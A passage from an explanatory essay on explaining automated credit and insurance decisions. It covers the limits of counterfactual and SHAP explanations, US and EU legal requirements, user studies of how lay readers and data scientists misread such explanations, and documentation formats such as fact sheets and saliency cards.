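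A lender whose model has hundreds of inputs couldn't list everything an applicant should leave alone, but it could run the model on a few common plans, such as changing jobs, paying off a card or moving house. Wachter and colleagues similarly suggested calculating a change in income together with a change in career. The lender would still need assumptions about what normally happens when people change jobs, but it has records of past applicants who did.

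Lenders have a reason to dislike such a letter, because it can reveal how they score applicants. Anyone who guesses that the score is a simple sum can work out the whole rule from two of the letter's figures, $48,500 at three years and $50,000 at zero. Reconstructing a larger model would take many more answers, but Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist long lists of counterfactuals and interactive tools because these could eventually reveal the model. A lender that worries about people copying or gaming its model will prefer the short letter that misled Ines.

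### What the law requires

Neither American nor European law clearly requires a lender to tell applicants about the limits of an explanation. Both require accurate explanations, and a few provisions deal with closely related matters.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give refused applicants a right to specific reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored and include every principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. It doesn't require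 lenders to disclose how they selected the reasons. Barocas and colleagues think lenders should, at an absolute minimum, disclose this method, and want the law to require it.

The bureau has dealt with complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, printed in the Federal Register (2022), it told creditors that they may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It added in a footnote that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model. Creditors must be able to validate the approximation, it wrote, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The footnote concerns a limit of the explanation as well as the model, but the bureau was addressing lenders and didn't ask them to pass the warning on to applicants.

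In the second document, Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) warned lenders against giving vague reasons or ticking the closest item on its sample form when the real reason was something else. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would probably need to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

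The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists them. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The duty to give accurate reasons still applies because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The circulars were statements of policy and created no legal requirements of their own, but without them lenders no longer have an explicit reminder that explanation tools can be wrong. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. The three changes listed in a law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), do not concern these notices.

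In the European Union, the main provision is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information suggesting her credit standing was very good.

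The Court held that people in CK's position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give this explanation even if the system is complex. The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual.

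A European version of Ines's letter might therefore pass, at least in that respect. The judgment does not discuss the assumption that everything else stays the same. It also requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data went into the decision. That would have helped Ines more, because she would have learned that her years in the job counted.

The judgment comes closest to addressing the quality of explanations when it discusses the agency's contradictory answers. If the actual assessment produced a different result from the one the agency reported to CK, the agency must explain the difference. This amounts to a duty to account for an unfaithful explanation. CK could invoke it only because the contradiction was obvious, and a plausible but incorrect explanation would have given her no reason to complain.

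An expert for the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court did not require all of that. If a company objects that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access in trade-secret cases is incompatible with the GDPR. A lender therefore could not refuse Ines access solely because it feared revealing its formula. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling leaves the Austrian court to decide CK's case.

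The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for high-risk systems, which include those that assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Article 13 requires suppliers of such systems to give users instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limitations. The user here is the lender, so applicants wouldn't see these instructions. Article 86 entitles applicants to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the text reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It does not mention the reliability of those explanations. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 86* page adds that the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR will often come first.

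Both provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in its Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 13 will apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has applied since August. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk were postponed. On this reading, the right will probably have little effect on lending before December 2027.

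### Ranges instead of single figures

Some of the trouble with Ines's letter came from its single exact figure. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each input, and every combination within those ranges leads to the desired outcome. For Ines, the ranges might be an income of $49,000 to $52,000 and two to five years in the job. The worst combination, $49,000 and two years, scores exactly 100. Ines would have seen that her years in the job mattered and that zero was outside the range. She would also have had some room for error, though her income target would have been $500 higher than the single figure.

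Ranges do not describe what happens outside them. At $50,000, Ines would get the loan with no years in the job. If she took the lower bound of two years as a strict requirement, she might turn down a job that would have qualified her.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether such ranges help people. They recruited 236 participants online and used Dutch house prices instead of loans. A model predicted each price from ten inputs, such as living area and year of construction. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no explanation, SHAP values, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals showed changes that would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000, and each range covered a tenth of the input's full scale.

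The experiment had three stages:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and their group's type of explanation, and then estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the details of the house and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. Afterwards they saw the right answers and the explanation.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. In half of these, Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten inputs.

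In the first stage, people shown ranges estimated prices significantly better than people shown no explanation (p < 0.05). People shown a single counterfactual (p = 0.079) or SHAP values (p = 0.163) did not. In the second stage, no group was significantly better than another at estimating either the price or the AI's prediction. In the third stage, people shown ranges chose the AI significantly more often than people shown no explanation, but only when they could see all the inputs.

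Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, so their results don't support their conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other two. A result just below the usual significance threshold and another just above it can easily come from effects of about the same size. The gain in understanding is also doubtful. In the first stage, people could see the AI's prediction, so they could improve by staying closer to it. The second stage tested more directly whether they had learned how the model behaved, and the ranges made no measurable difference there.

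The extra reliance in the third stage was probably sensible, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the AI's accuracy was fixed, so the experiment can't show whether people with ranges would rely less on a worse model. It also can't show whether ranges lead to better plans, because nobody had to act on an explanation. For refused borrowers, the case for ranges still rests mainly on the reasoning about Ines.

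### Caveats that protect the lender

A lender might welcome caveats to protect itself rather than to inform applicants. Suppose Ines's first letter had ended with "These reasons are approximate and do not guarantee future approval." When she complains about her second refusal, the lender can point to that sentence. It takes no effort to write, fits every applicant, and moves the risk of bad advice from the lender to her. Critics of the written warning that accompanies risk scores in Wisconsin's courts similarly worry that an institution can attach a warning and carry on as before.

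The law already limits lenders' ability to excuse inaccurate reasons by disclosing that they might be wrong. In the United States, Regulation B requires accurate reasons, so a lender that admitted its stated reasons might not be the real ones would come close to confessing a violation. The 2022 circular explicitly ruled out a creditor's failure to understand its own methods as a defence. The circular has been withdrawn, but the requirement remains, although it is less effective when the main regulator is enforcing less. In Europe, the Court of Justice's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse has a similar effect.

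The law protects Ines much less against advice that turns out badly. The lender was accurate when it said of her first application that "$2,500 more income would have been enough", and it never promised her anything. Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. Barocas and colleagues don't commit to this proposal, but they accept that a counterfactual may not serve its purpose without such a guarantee.

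A promise would make a precise caveat more important. Under the original letter, Ines and the lender could argue about whether the promise covered an applicant who had changed jobs. They would have much less to argue about if the letter said, "If you apply within a year, are still in your present job and earn at least $48,500, we will approve you." The caveat would then state the terms of the promise, and Ines could hold the lender to them. Lenders would bear the risk that the economy worsened during the year, and might set higher targets to protect themselves.

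The objection is therefore strong against caveats that are too vague for anyone to check. Ines can do nothing with a warning that the explanation is "approximate", but the lender can check a specific caveat, that she would need $50,000 in a new job, by rerunning its formula. Leaving out the caveat wouldn't make the lender more responsible for its advice, and Ines would still have been refused a second time.

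A lender may choose the advice that earns it the most, and no wording can remove that conflict of interest. To address it, Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like the one lawyers owe their clients, that would require the lender to explain its decisions in the applicant's best interests.

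## Lay readers who draw too much from correct explanations

The advice in Ines's letter was correct, but the lender refused her again after she followed it. Her case is invented, so it can't show how often real people read too much into correct explanations. Xuan's research group measured the problem in an online experiment with 200 participants, reported in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023). The group later interviewed people about such mistakes and built a chatbot to address them.

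### Stated and left-out information

The experiment used two simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in a prediction. People can read both models directly, so the researchers didn't need a second algorithm that might describe them wrongly. Every explanation was therefore faithful, and any false conclusion had to come from how people read it. Baer and colleagues instead studied heatmaps that were themselves wrong.

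Participants saw four types of explanation:

- Model architecture, which is the model itself, such as the diagram of the tree.
- A decision surface, which is a plot that colours each combination of inputs according to the model's prediction.
- A counterfactual explanation.
- Feature importance, another name for feature attribution.

They then judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Some statements concerned information that the explanation gave, and others concerned information that it left out. For the second kind, "cannot infer" was the only correct answer. These invented statements about Nadia and Ines have the same form:

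| What the reader sees | Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's attribution: card use −9, loans −4, income −2 | Card use pulled Nadia's score down further than income did, compared with the average applicant. | true |
| The same attribution | Nadia would score higher if she used less of her card limit. | cannot infer |
| Ines's counterfactual: $2,500 more income would have been enough | With an income of $48,500 and no other change, Ines would have been approved. | true |
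| The same counterfactual | The lender ignores how long Ines has been in her job. | cannot infer |

Someone who knew the lenders' formulas could say that the second statement is true and the fourth is false, but the explanations alone don't settle either one.

Participants did well on statements about information that feature importance and decision surfaces contained, but they were also especially likely to infer things that these two types of explanation didn't show. They also struggled with counterfactuals, correctly judging only 39% of the statements about left-out information, when picking one of the three answers at random would give 33%. In the other 61% of cases, they gave a definite answer that the counterfactual couldn't support.

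People's confidence was about right for stated information, but they were overconfident when they misinterpreted an explanation. This matters for caveats because people who feel sure they understand a chart have no reason to look for a note or ask a question, as an unsure reader might.

Each explanation in the experiment came with a short description, so a brief note is not enough to stop people from reading too much into an explanation. The experiment had no group without such notes, so they may still have helped. Their content probably matters too. A lender that prints only "These contributions compare you with our average applicant" has described Nadia's chart without stating its limits, and shouldn't assume that she will work them out herself.

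### Whether clarity causes over-reading

The paper takes its title from a more ambitious conclusion. The researchers argued that highly accessible explanations may convince people that the explanations are truthful while also leading them to misinterpret what they see. If so, making a chart clearer could increase the risk that it misleads people.

The evidence that people over-read explanations more when they are easier to read is much weaker than the evidence that people over-read at all, because it comes from comparing only four types of explanation. If ease of reading had nothing to do with over-reading, the two easiest types would still be the two most over-read one time in six, by chance. Recruiting more participants would make each type's score more precise, but it would not add more types to compare.

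If understanding an explanation encourages over-reading, the people who best understand the stated information might be expected to do worst on the left-out information. The researchers found no significant link of this kind across individuals (p = 0.10). One could still exist, because careful people may do better on both kinds of statement, which would hide it. But without evidence of that link, the conclusion depends on the evidence from the four types.

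The choice of statements could also account for the pattern. Different types of explanation leave out different things, so each type needs its own set of statements about what it leaves out, and people are more likely to accept some statements than others. Almost anyone would agree that Nadia would score higher if she used less of her card limit, because it is common knowledge that lenders dislike heavy borrowing. Few people would claim to know from the same chart how many applicants the lender refused last year. Feature importance would therefore look more misleading if its set included several statements like the first than if it included only statements like the second.

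Another problem with the card statement is that a participant may answer "true" based on what she knows about lending rather than on the chart. The test counts this as a misreading of the explanation, although she may simply have answered a slightly different question.

"Cannot infer" is also a natural answer for someone who is confused. A reader who doesn't know that explanations have limits might answer "true" or "false" whenever she thinks she can follow the explanation, and "cannot infer" whenever she is lost. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that she is right about every stated fact she thinks she can judge.

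| | Easy explanation | Hard explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Statements she thinks she can judge | 90% | 60% |
| Correct on stated information | 90% | 60% |
| Correct on left-out information | 10% | 40% |

The hard explanation appears to make the reader four times better at recognising what is missing, although she has recognised nothing in either case. Confidence ratings could help, because a reader who has noticed the limit should choose "cannot infer" more confidently than one who is confused.

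A better test would use the same statement with several types of explanation. For example, "Closing one loan would raise Nadia's score" is in scope for an ICE curve but out of scope for an attribution, so only the correct answer would change. The test would also need many more than four explanations, preferably including easy and hard versions of the same type. Until someone runs it, designers have little reason to make explanations harder to read, though they have good reason to worry about what people infer from clear ones.

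### From single cases to the whole model

A SHAP chart describes one prediction, but people who see many such charts form ideas about how the model works in general. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied how well these ideas hold up when tested. They looked for the illusion of explanatory depth, a bias that the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named in 2002. People tend to think they understand how things like bicycles work, then rate their understanding lower once they have to explain how.

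The participants played private lenders on an invented lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. The model used seven inputs, including credit history and number of dependents. Red cells marked details that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32%, and blue cells marked details that lowered it. Hovering over a cell showed the size of the effect. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points. Participants could also load new sets of requests and make up an applicant to see what the model would predict.

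Chromik and colleagues ran the study twice. In one version, a moderator guided 40 people from a university mailing list by video call. In the other, 107 people worked alone online. Most participants in both groups reported no practical knowledge of AI, though the online study admitted only people with a degree. At each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the inputs, 4 meant they understood the inputs' relative importance, and 7 meant they also understood the exact effects of particular values and how inputs interacted.

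| Stage | Average rating, with moderator | Average rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the test questions asked which of five risk ranges the model would predict for an applicant, and two asked which of three applicants it would rate as most or least risky. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. People with a moderator averaged 2.85 and people online averaged 2.66, so they had learned only a little.

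People did not lower their ratings after taking the test, but 67% of the online group and 45% of the moderated group did after seeing their results. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, who spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with about seven for the online group. The online participants also explored the table for less than half as long, scored slightly lower and felt more confident in their answers. Having a moderator present may have made people think harder, but the two groups came from different places, which may also have contributed to the difference.

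Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show how they turned correct local explanations into false general rules. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other inputs, and found an exception only after loading several more sets of applicants. Another remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but missed that gender also mattered. Some assumed that having more dependents would always move the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Nadia's lender would have confused them in the same way, because a second loan raises an applicant's score and a third lowers it.

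These are all out-of-scope inferences, since a SHAP value for one applicant doesn't guarantee anything about the next. But the study doesn't show that SHAP created the illusion. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only a list of predictions. If we treat the final rating of 3.64 as the realistic one, they overestimated their understanding by 1.11 points after exploring the SHAP table, and at least 0.69 of that was there before they saw any explanation. Nobody went through the later stages without explanations, so we can't tell whether such people would have lowered their ratings just as much.

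The final rating may not be realistic either. Someone who chose 4 claimed only to know which inputs mattered more than others. Predicting the right risk range also requires knowing how large the effects are and how they combine. Such a person could get three questions out of eight right without having overestimated her understanding, then lower her rating because that score feels like a failure. However, how far people lowered their ratings depended on how many questions they had got right, so they weren't just reacting to having been tested.

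Chromik and colleagues suggest using a similar procedure to calibrate people's sense of their own understanding, perhaps during onboarding. A quiz with feedback shows people a particular mistake they have made, whereas a written caveat leaves them to apply a general warning to themselves. Most participants said the procedure had helped them judge their understanding better (85% with a moderator and 69% online). It took around half an hour, which is reasonable for a loan officer who will use a system every day but far too long for someone reading a refusal letter. The study ended with the ratings, so it can't show whether people who lowered their ratings made better lending decisions afterwards.

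### Adding context to the chart

A company could give readers more information instead of testing them. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2021) tried this with a car-insurance pricing tool in *Contextualising local explanations for non-expert users*. They started with a feature attribution for the price and added information about the machine-learning system, insurance, and outside factors that might influence the prediction.

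An invented quote shows what this could mean in practice. A 50-year-old who passed his driving test last year sees that his age lowers his price by €80 and his driving experience raises it by €150. The company could add these notes:

- About the system: "Each amount compares you with our average customer."
- About insurance: "New drivers have more accidents at every age, so we look at age and experience separately."
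- About outside factors: "Repair costs rose this year, which affects everyone's price."

Without the second note, the customer might think the chart contradicts itself, since older drivers have usually been driving for longer. In their later typology of explanation failures, Bove and colleagues call explanations "competing" when their parts seem to conflict, and list them as one reason people misunderstand SHAP. They suggest that presenting expert knowledge alongside the chart could clear up some confusion.

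Only the first and third notes are caveats. The first limits what the numbers mean, and the third covers something the chart leaves out. The second gives a sensible reason for the price, but the model learned from data and may treat new drivers differently for another reason, such as the kinds of cars they buy. This note could make the chart more plausible without making it more faithful, and encourage the customer to read even more into it.

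The pilot results were encouraging but preliminary. *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) reports the full experiment, which tested four versions of an insurance interface on 80 participants. Some versions added context, and some let people explore the explanation. The researchers measured both objective understanding and satisfaction.

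Context significantly increased satisfaction, but its effect on objective understanding fell just short of statistical significance. This is weak evidence of a benefit, and the experiment was too small to show that context doesn't help. Even with 40 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a few lines of text.

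A company that tested only for satisfaction would have counted the added context as a clear success. It would also have approved of the tools for exploring the explanation, which made people more satisfied too, though combining them with context brought no further improvement. Chromik's online participants had tools of this kind that let them make up applicants and watch the prediction change, but they got only a third of the test questions right.

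## Data scientists, and documents that list a method's limits

Most of Chromik's participants had no practical knowledge of AI, which might explain why they overestimated what they had learned from SHAP. Data scientists have the training those participants lacked, but they misread explanations too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools and then surveyed 197.

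### Faults planted in census data

The researchers first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong in their daily work. They built those problems into a public dataset from the 1994 US census and trained models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven people from the same company explored the data, a model and its explanations in an interactive notebook, with a printed tutorial.

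Five of the 11 saw SHAP charts of a model that combined many decision trees. The other six saw charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each input its own score and adds up the scores. Nadia's lender uses a GAM. A GAM doesn't need a second algorithm to explain it, because a plot of each input's score shows exactly what the model does with that input.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by (of 11) |
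|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age | 4 |
| One category under several names | Labelled federal workers in three different ways | 1 |
| The same information twice | Included education as two separate inputs | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Old data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work well today | 10 |
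| Too few cases to learn from | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

In the last two rows, the question hinted at the problem. The first four faults were harder to catch because participants had to notice for themselves that something was odd in the charts or data. They did so in only 11 of 44 chances, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

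Suppose 20 people in a dataset really are 38, and eight of them are high earners. If someone fills in 38 for another 22 high earners whose ages are missing, 30 of the 42 people listed as 38 are high earners, or 71% instead of 40%. The model learns that being 38 predicts a high income, and the chart correctly shows a spike at that age. This faithful explanation is useful because the spike looks wrong, but only if the reader asks what caused it.

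Some participants explained the spike away instead. One observed that age 38 had the most positive influence on income, admitted not knowing why, and decided it made sense. Another compared average ages, found that they agreed with SHAP, and rated their confidence at 7. But this check used the same altered ages, so it couldn't reveal the fault. Two others largely stopped using the tools, one after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores.

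The tools' popularity also reassured people. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed there was a reason for showing them.

### Misread axes and swapped labels

For the survey, Kaur and colleagues used the same data and models and again gave everyone access to a tutorial. They asked participants to describe what the charts' axes represented. One axis of each chart showed a score for how much an input contributed to the prediction.

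| Description of the score | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one input | Chart of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly correct | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

The bottom row is the most worrying. Someone who wrote only "SHAP value" may have known more than they wrote, but people in the bottom row often thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income category. That is like thinking the −4 for Nadia's loans is her credit score.

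People who saw GAM charts answered more questions correctly and reported less mental effort than people who saw SHAP charts. The two tools also draw their charts differently, so the advantage may come from the drawings as well as the simpler model. In the notebook study, many participants didn't notice that the axes of different charts covered different ranges, and so misjudged how much each input contributed.

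About half of those surveyed saw charts with the inputs' names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were significantly less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less confident that the explanations were reasonable. If they noticed a problem, they seem to have blamed the model for a fault in the explanation. They were no more likely than the others to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated it favourably.

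People who had worked with machine learning for longer tended to read the charts more accurately and be less willing to deploy the model. But one person with four years' experience saw no problems in the rearranged charts, and another with two months' was worried by the spike in ages.

### Expecting two methods in one

A data scientist can also read a chart's axes correctly and still expect the wrong thing from the method behind it. Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts, computer scientists at Eindhoven University of Technology, studied such expectations and described their findings in *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in the university's newspaper, Cursor. They distinguish two ways of measuring a feature's importance. A gradient-based method changes the input very slightly and measures how the prediction responds. An ablation-based method removes the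 information in the input, for example by replacing a person's age with every other possible age, and measures how much the prediction changes on average.

For Nadia's card use, a gradient-based method gives −0.5, because her score drops by half a point for each extra percentage point of her limit that she uses. Comparing her with the average applicant gives −9. Both numbers are correct, but only −0.5 is the rate at which her score would change if she used slightly more or less of her limit.

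Many of the data scientists Collaris and Weerts interviewed had expectations that didn't match what the methods do, and some expected feature importance to combine the two approaches. They would presumably want bars that add up to the prediction and also show the effect of a small change. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls these properties additivity and actionability. SHAP is additive but not always actionable, while LIME is actionable but not additive.

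The article doesn't give the number of people who hold each misconception, and not all data scientists share them. Nearly all the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed, for instance, knew that LIME and SHAP scores measure different things. Weerts blames the confusion partly on convenience, since people see a nice, widely used software package and import it.

One possible remedy is to show the assumption in the chart. A waterfall plot, for instance, joins SHAP's bars end to end to show that they add up to the prediction. Collaris and colleagues compared waterfall plots with ordinary bar charts and force plots in two online experiments with a total of 546 lay people, using explanations about house prices. Waterfall plots worked no better than bar charts, although the questions tested whether people understood that contributions add up. Force plots seemed to do worse.

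### Experts who doubt the wrong thing

Six years after the census study, data scientists still had similar difficulties. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 experts and 11 novices as they used SHAP and a written tutorial to explore data on the Titanic's passengers. The study did not exactly replicate the earlier one. "Expert" was a relative term, because all the participants were between 21 and 30, and the researchers sorted them by a test of AI literacy and an interview about their work.

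Novices treated SHAP as the truth about the model and rarely checked it against anything else. Experts formed their own hypotheses first and often dismissed SHAP's output. On ten questions about the data and the model, novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%, but with such small groups the gap could easily be due to chance. Both groups were very confident, at about 6 out of 7.

The experts sometimes doubted the wrong thing. When SHAP charts showed signs that the model had overfitted to unusual cases, several experts distrusted SHAP as a result. Only two recognised that the problem lay in the data and the model, and that SHAP had helped to expose it. People in the earlier survey had made the reverse mistake and doubted the model because of a mislabelled explanation. A general warning to be careful would not have helped either group work out what to doubt.

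One expert saw a SHAP value of −0.86 and couldn't tell whether it was a slope. It was not, and a sentence beside the chart could have made that clear. Naqvi and colleagues had supplied a tutorial, on which experts spent 8.7% of their session (roughly six minutes) and novices 12.1% (roughly eight minutes).

### Explainability Fact Sheets

Researchers have mostly responded to such problems with more systematic documentation. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, proposed that every explanation method should come with a structured description of its abilities and limits. Their template has 36 entries under five headings, which they call dimensions:

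- Functional requirements (nine entries) cover what the method can explain, such as the kinds of model and data it works with.
- Operational requirements (ten) cover how people use it, including the intended audience and the background knowledge they need.
- Usability requirements (eleven) cover the explanation from the reader's side, such as whether it is truthful, short and possible to act on.
- Safety requirements (four) cover what the explanation gives away about the model, and whether it stays the same when someone runs the method again.
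- Validation requirements (two) cover tests with people and tests with artificial data.

The last functional entry, "Caveats and Assumptions", is for any limits that don't fit elsewhere. It might record that a method assumes independent inputs, or that its developers tested it only on short texts. Other entries also include caveats. In one, the author should warn readers if the explanation isn't causal. In another, Sokol and Flach recommend listing sources of uncertainty, including the model's confidence in its prediction. They reason that a poor prediction can't have a sensible explanation. High confidence doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation, though, since Alice's model was confident while its explanations changed from run to run.

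The template also separates a method's theory from its implementation, the program people run. A programmer's shortcut can break a guarantee that the method has in theory. Sokol and Flach therefore want authors to mark whether each entry describes the theory, the program or both. In their own sheet for LIME, they note that the method may sort numbers into ranges when it explains tables. A chart might then have a bar for "age between 15 and 18", which applies to the whole range and can't show what difference one more year within it would make.

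### A short sheet for Ines's lender

Suppose Ines's lender has a program that looks for counterfactuals. It raises one input at a time, income in steps of $500 and years in the job in steps of one, until the model approves the applicant. It then divides each successful change by the typical spread of that input and reports the smaller result. If the spreads are $20,000 and five years, Ines's two options of $2,500 and five years count as 0.125 and 1, so her letter mentions only income. A shortened sheet might look like this:

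| Dimension | Entry | What the lender writes |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Scope | The program explains one refusal. Its figures do not apply to anyone else. |
| Functional | Caveats and assumptions | In theory, the method finds the smallest change that leads to approval. Our program changes one input and keeps the rest fixed, so it misses combinations such as $1,500 more income and two more years in the job. |
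| Operational | Audience | Refused applicants with no training in machine learning. |
| Operational | Causality | Reaching the target changes the model's decision. It may not make the applicant more likely to repay. |
| Usability | Actionability | Applicants can change both inputs, but only slowly. A new job sets the years back to zero. |
| Safety | Information leakage | Each answer reveals a point at which the decision changes. |
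| Safety | Invariance | Repeated runs give the same answer until we retrain the model. |
| Validation | Artificial data | We reran the model on 1,000 recommended changes, and it approved all of them. |
| Validation | User study | None. |

The perfect score in the validation test would not have predicted Ines's second refusal, because the test, like the program, changes one input and keeps the rest fixed. The fact she needed is in the actionability entry, which the method's inventor couldn't have written because it depends on which inputs this lender uses.

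A general sheet can therefore describe a method correctly but be wrong about a particular explanation. Sokol's teaching slides, *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, apply the template to the case of a refused applicant who would have got a loan if he had been ten years younger. The slides give the explanation a tick in brackets for actionability, although nobody can become younger and the original paper uses age as an example of an input that leaves people with no options. The tick presumably reflects what counterfactual methods can do when restricted to inputs people can change.

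### Saliency Cards and Model Cards

In *Saliency Cards* (2022), Boggust, Suresh and colleagues designed a shorter document for saliency methods, among which they include SHAP and LIME. They reviewed 33 evaluations and 25 papers that introduced methods, and settled on ten attributes. Five describe how a method works, such as whether it gives the same result every time and how much it depends on the user's settings. Three describe whether its output changes when the input, the model or the label being examined changes. The last two concern what people see, namely whether the map highlights more than it needs to and whether the brightest areas are the most important.

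An example with X-rays shows why a setting can need a warning. Integrated Gradients compares an image with a baseline, often a completely black image. For each pixel, it computes

attribution = (pixel's brightness − baseline's brightness) × average slope

where the slope measures how strongly the model responds to the pixel on the way from the baseline to the image. If black has a brightness of 0, every black pixel gets (0 − 0) × slope = 0, however much it affects the prediction. Black pixels in an X-ray can be part of a fracture, and a map made with the default setting would then show them as unimportant. A saliency card would tell the software's developer to choose another baseline or another method.

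The better-known Model Cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, document a trained model rather than an explanation. They describe, for example, the model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. A model card for Nadia's lender could warn that the model misjudges three applicants in ten. That card would stay the same if the lender switched from SHAP to LIME, just as a saliency card for SHAP would stay the same if the lender replaced its model. Someone at the lender would still have to write down the limits that come from using SHAP with this particular model and data, some of which depend on which applicants the chart compares Nadia with and how strongly the lender's inputs correlate.

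Documents of this kind can also leave out limits altogether. Partnership on AI's *Making It Easier to Compare the Tools for Explainable AI* describes a one-page "XAI Toolsheet" for software packages. It acknowledges that practitioners need to understand a tool's limitations. The sheet's 22 dimensions include the licence, the year of release and the supported types of data, but none is specifically about assumptions or known failures.

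### Whether these documents change anything

The best direct evidence comes from nine interviews that Boggust and colleagues held about their cards. Eight participants had used saliency methods before, and the ninth, a radiologist, had not. All eight had chosen methods partly for their popularity and rarely considered whether a method suited their task. After ranking the attributes by importance to their work, participants could compare the cards and pick a suitable method within minutes.

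Their priorities also conflicted. A computational biologist who worked with long protein sequences wanted maps that highlighted as little as possible, since colleagues would otherwise have to study hundreds of features. A developer of saliency methods worried that such maps would hide features that mattered. The radiologist was uncomfortable with methods that give a different map each time, while another developer thought the variation could reveal several reasons for one prediction. These disagreements are a good reason to list each method's attributes separately instead of giving it a single grade.

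The interviews show that people can use a card when its designers hand it to them and talk them through it. Four of the nine participants came from the researchers' professional network, and no one chose a method without a card as a comparison. The study also didn't follow up with participants at their jobs or test whether the methods they picked led to fewer mistakes.

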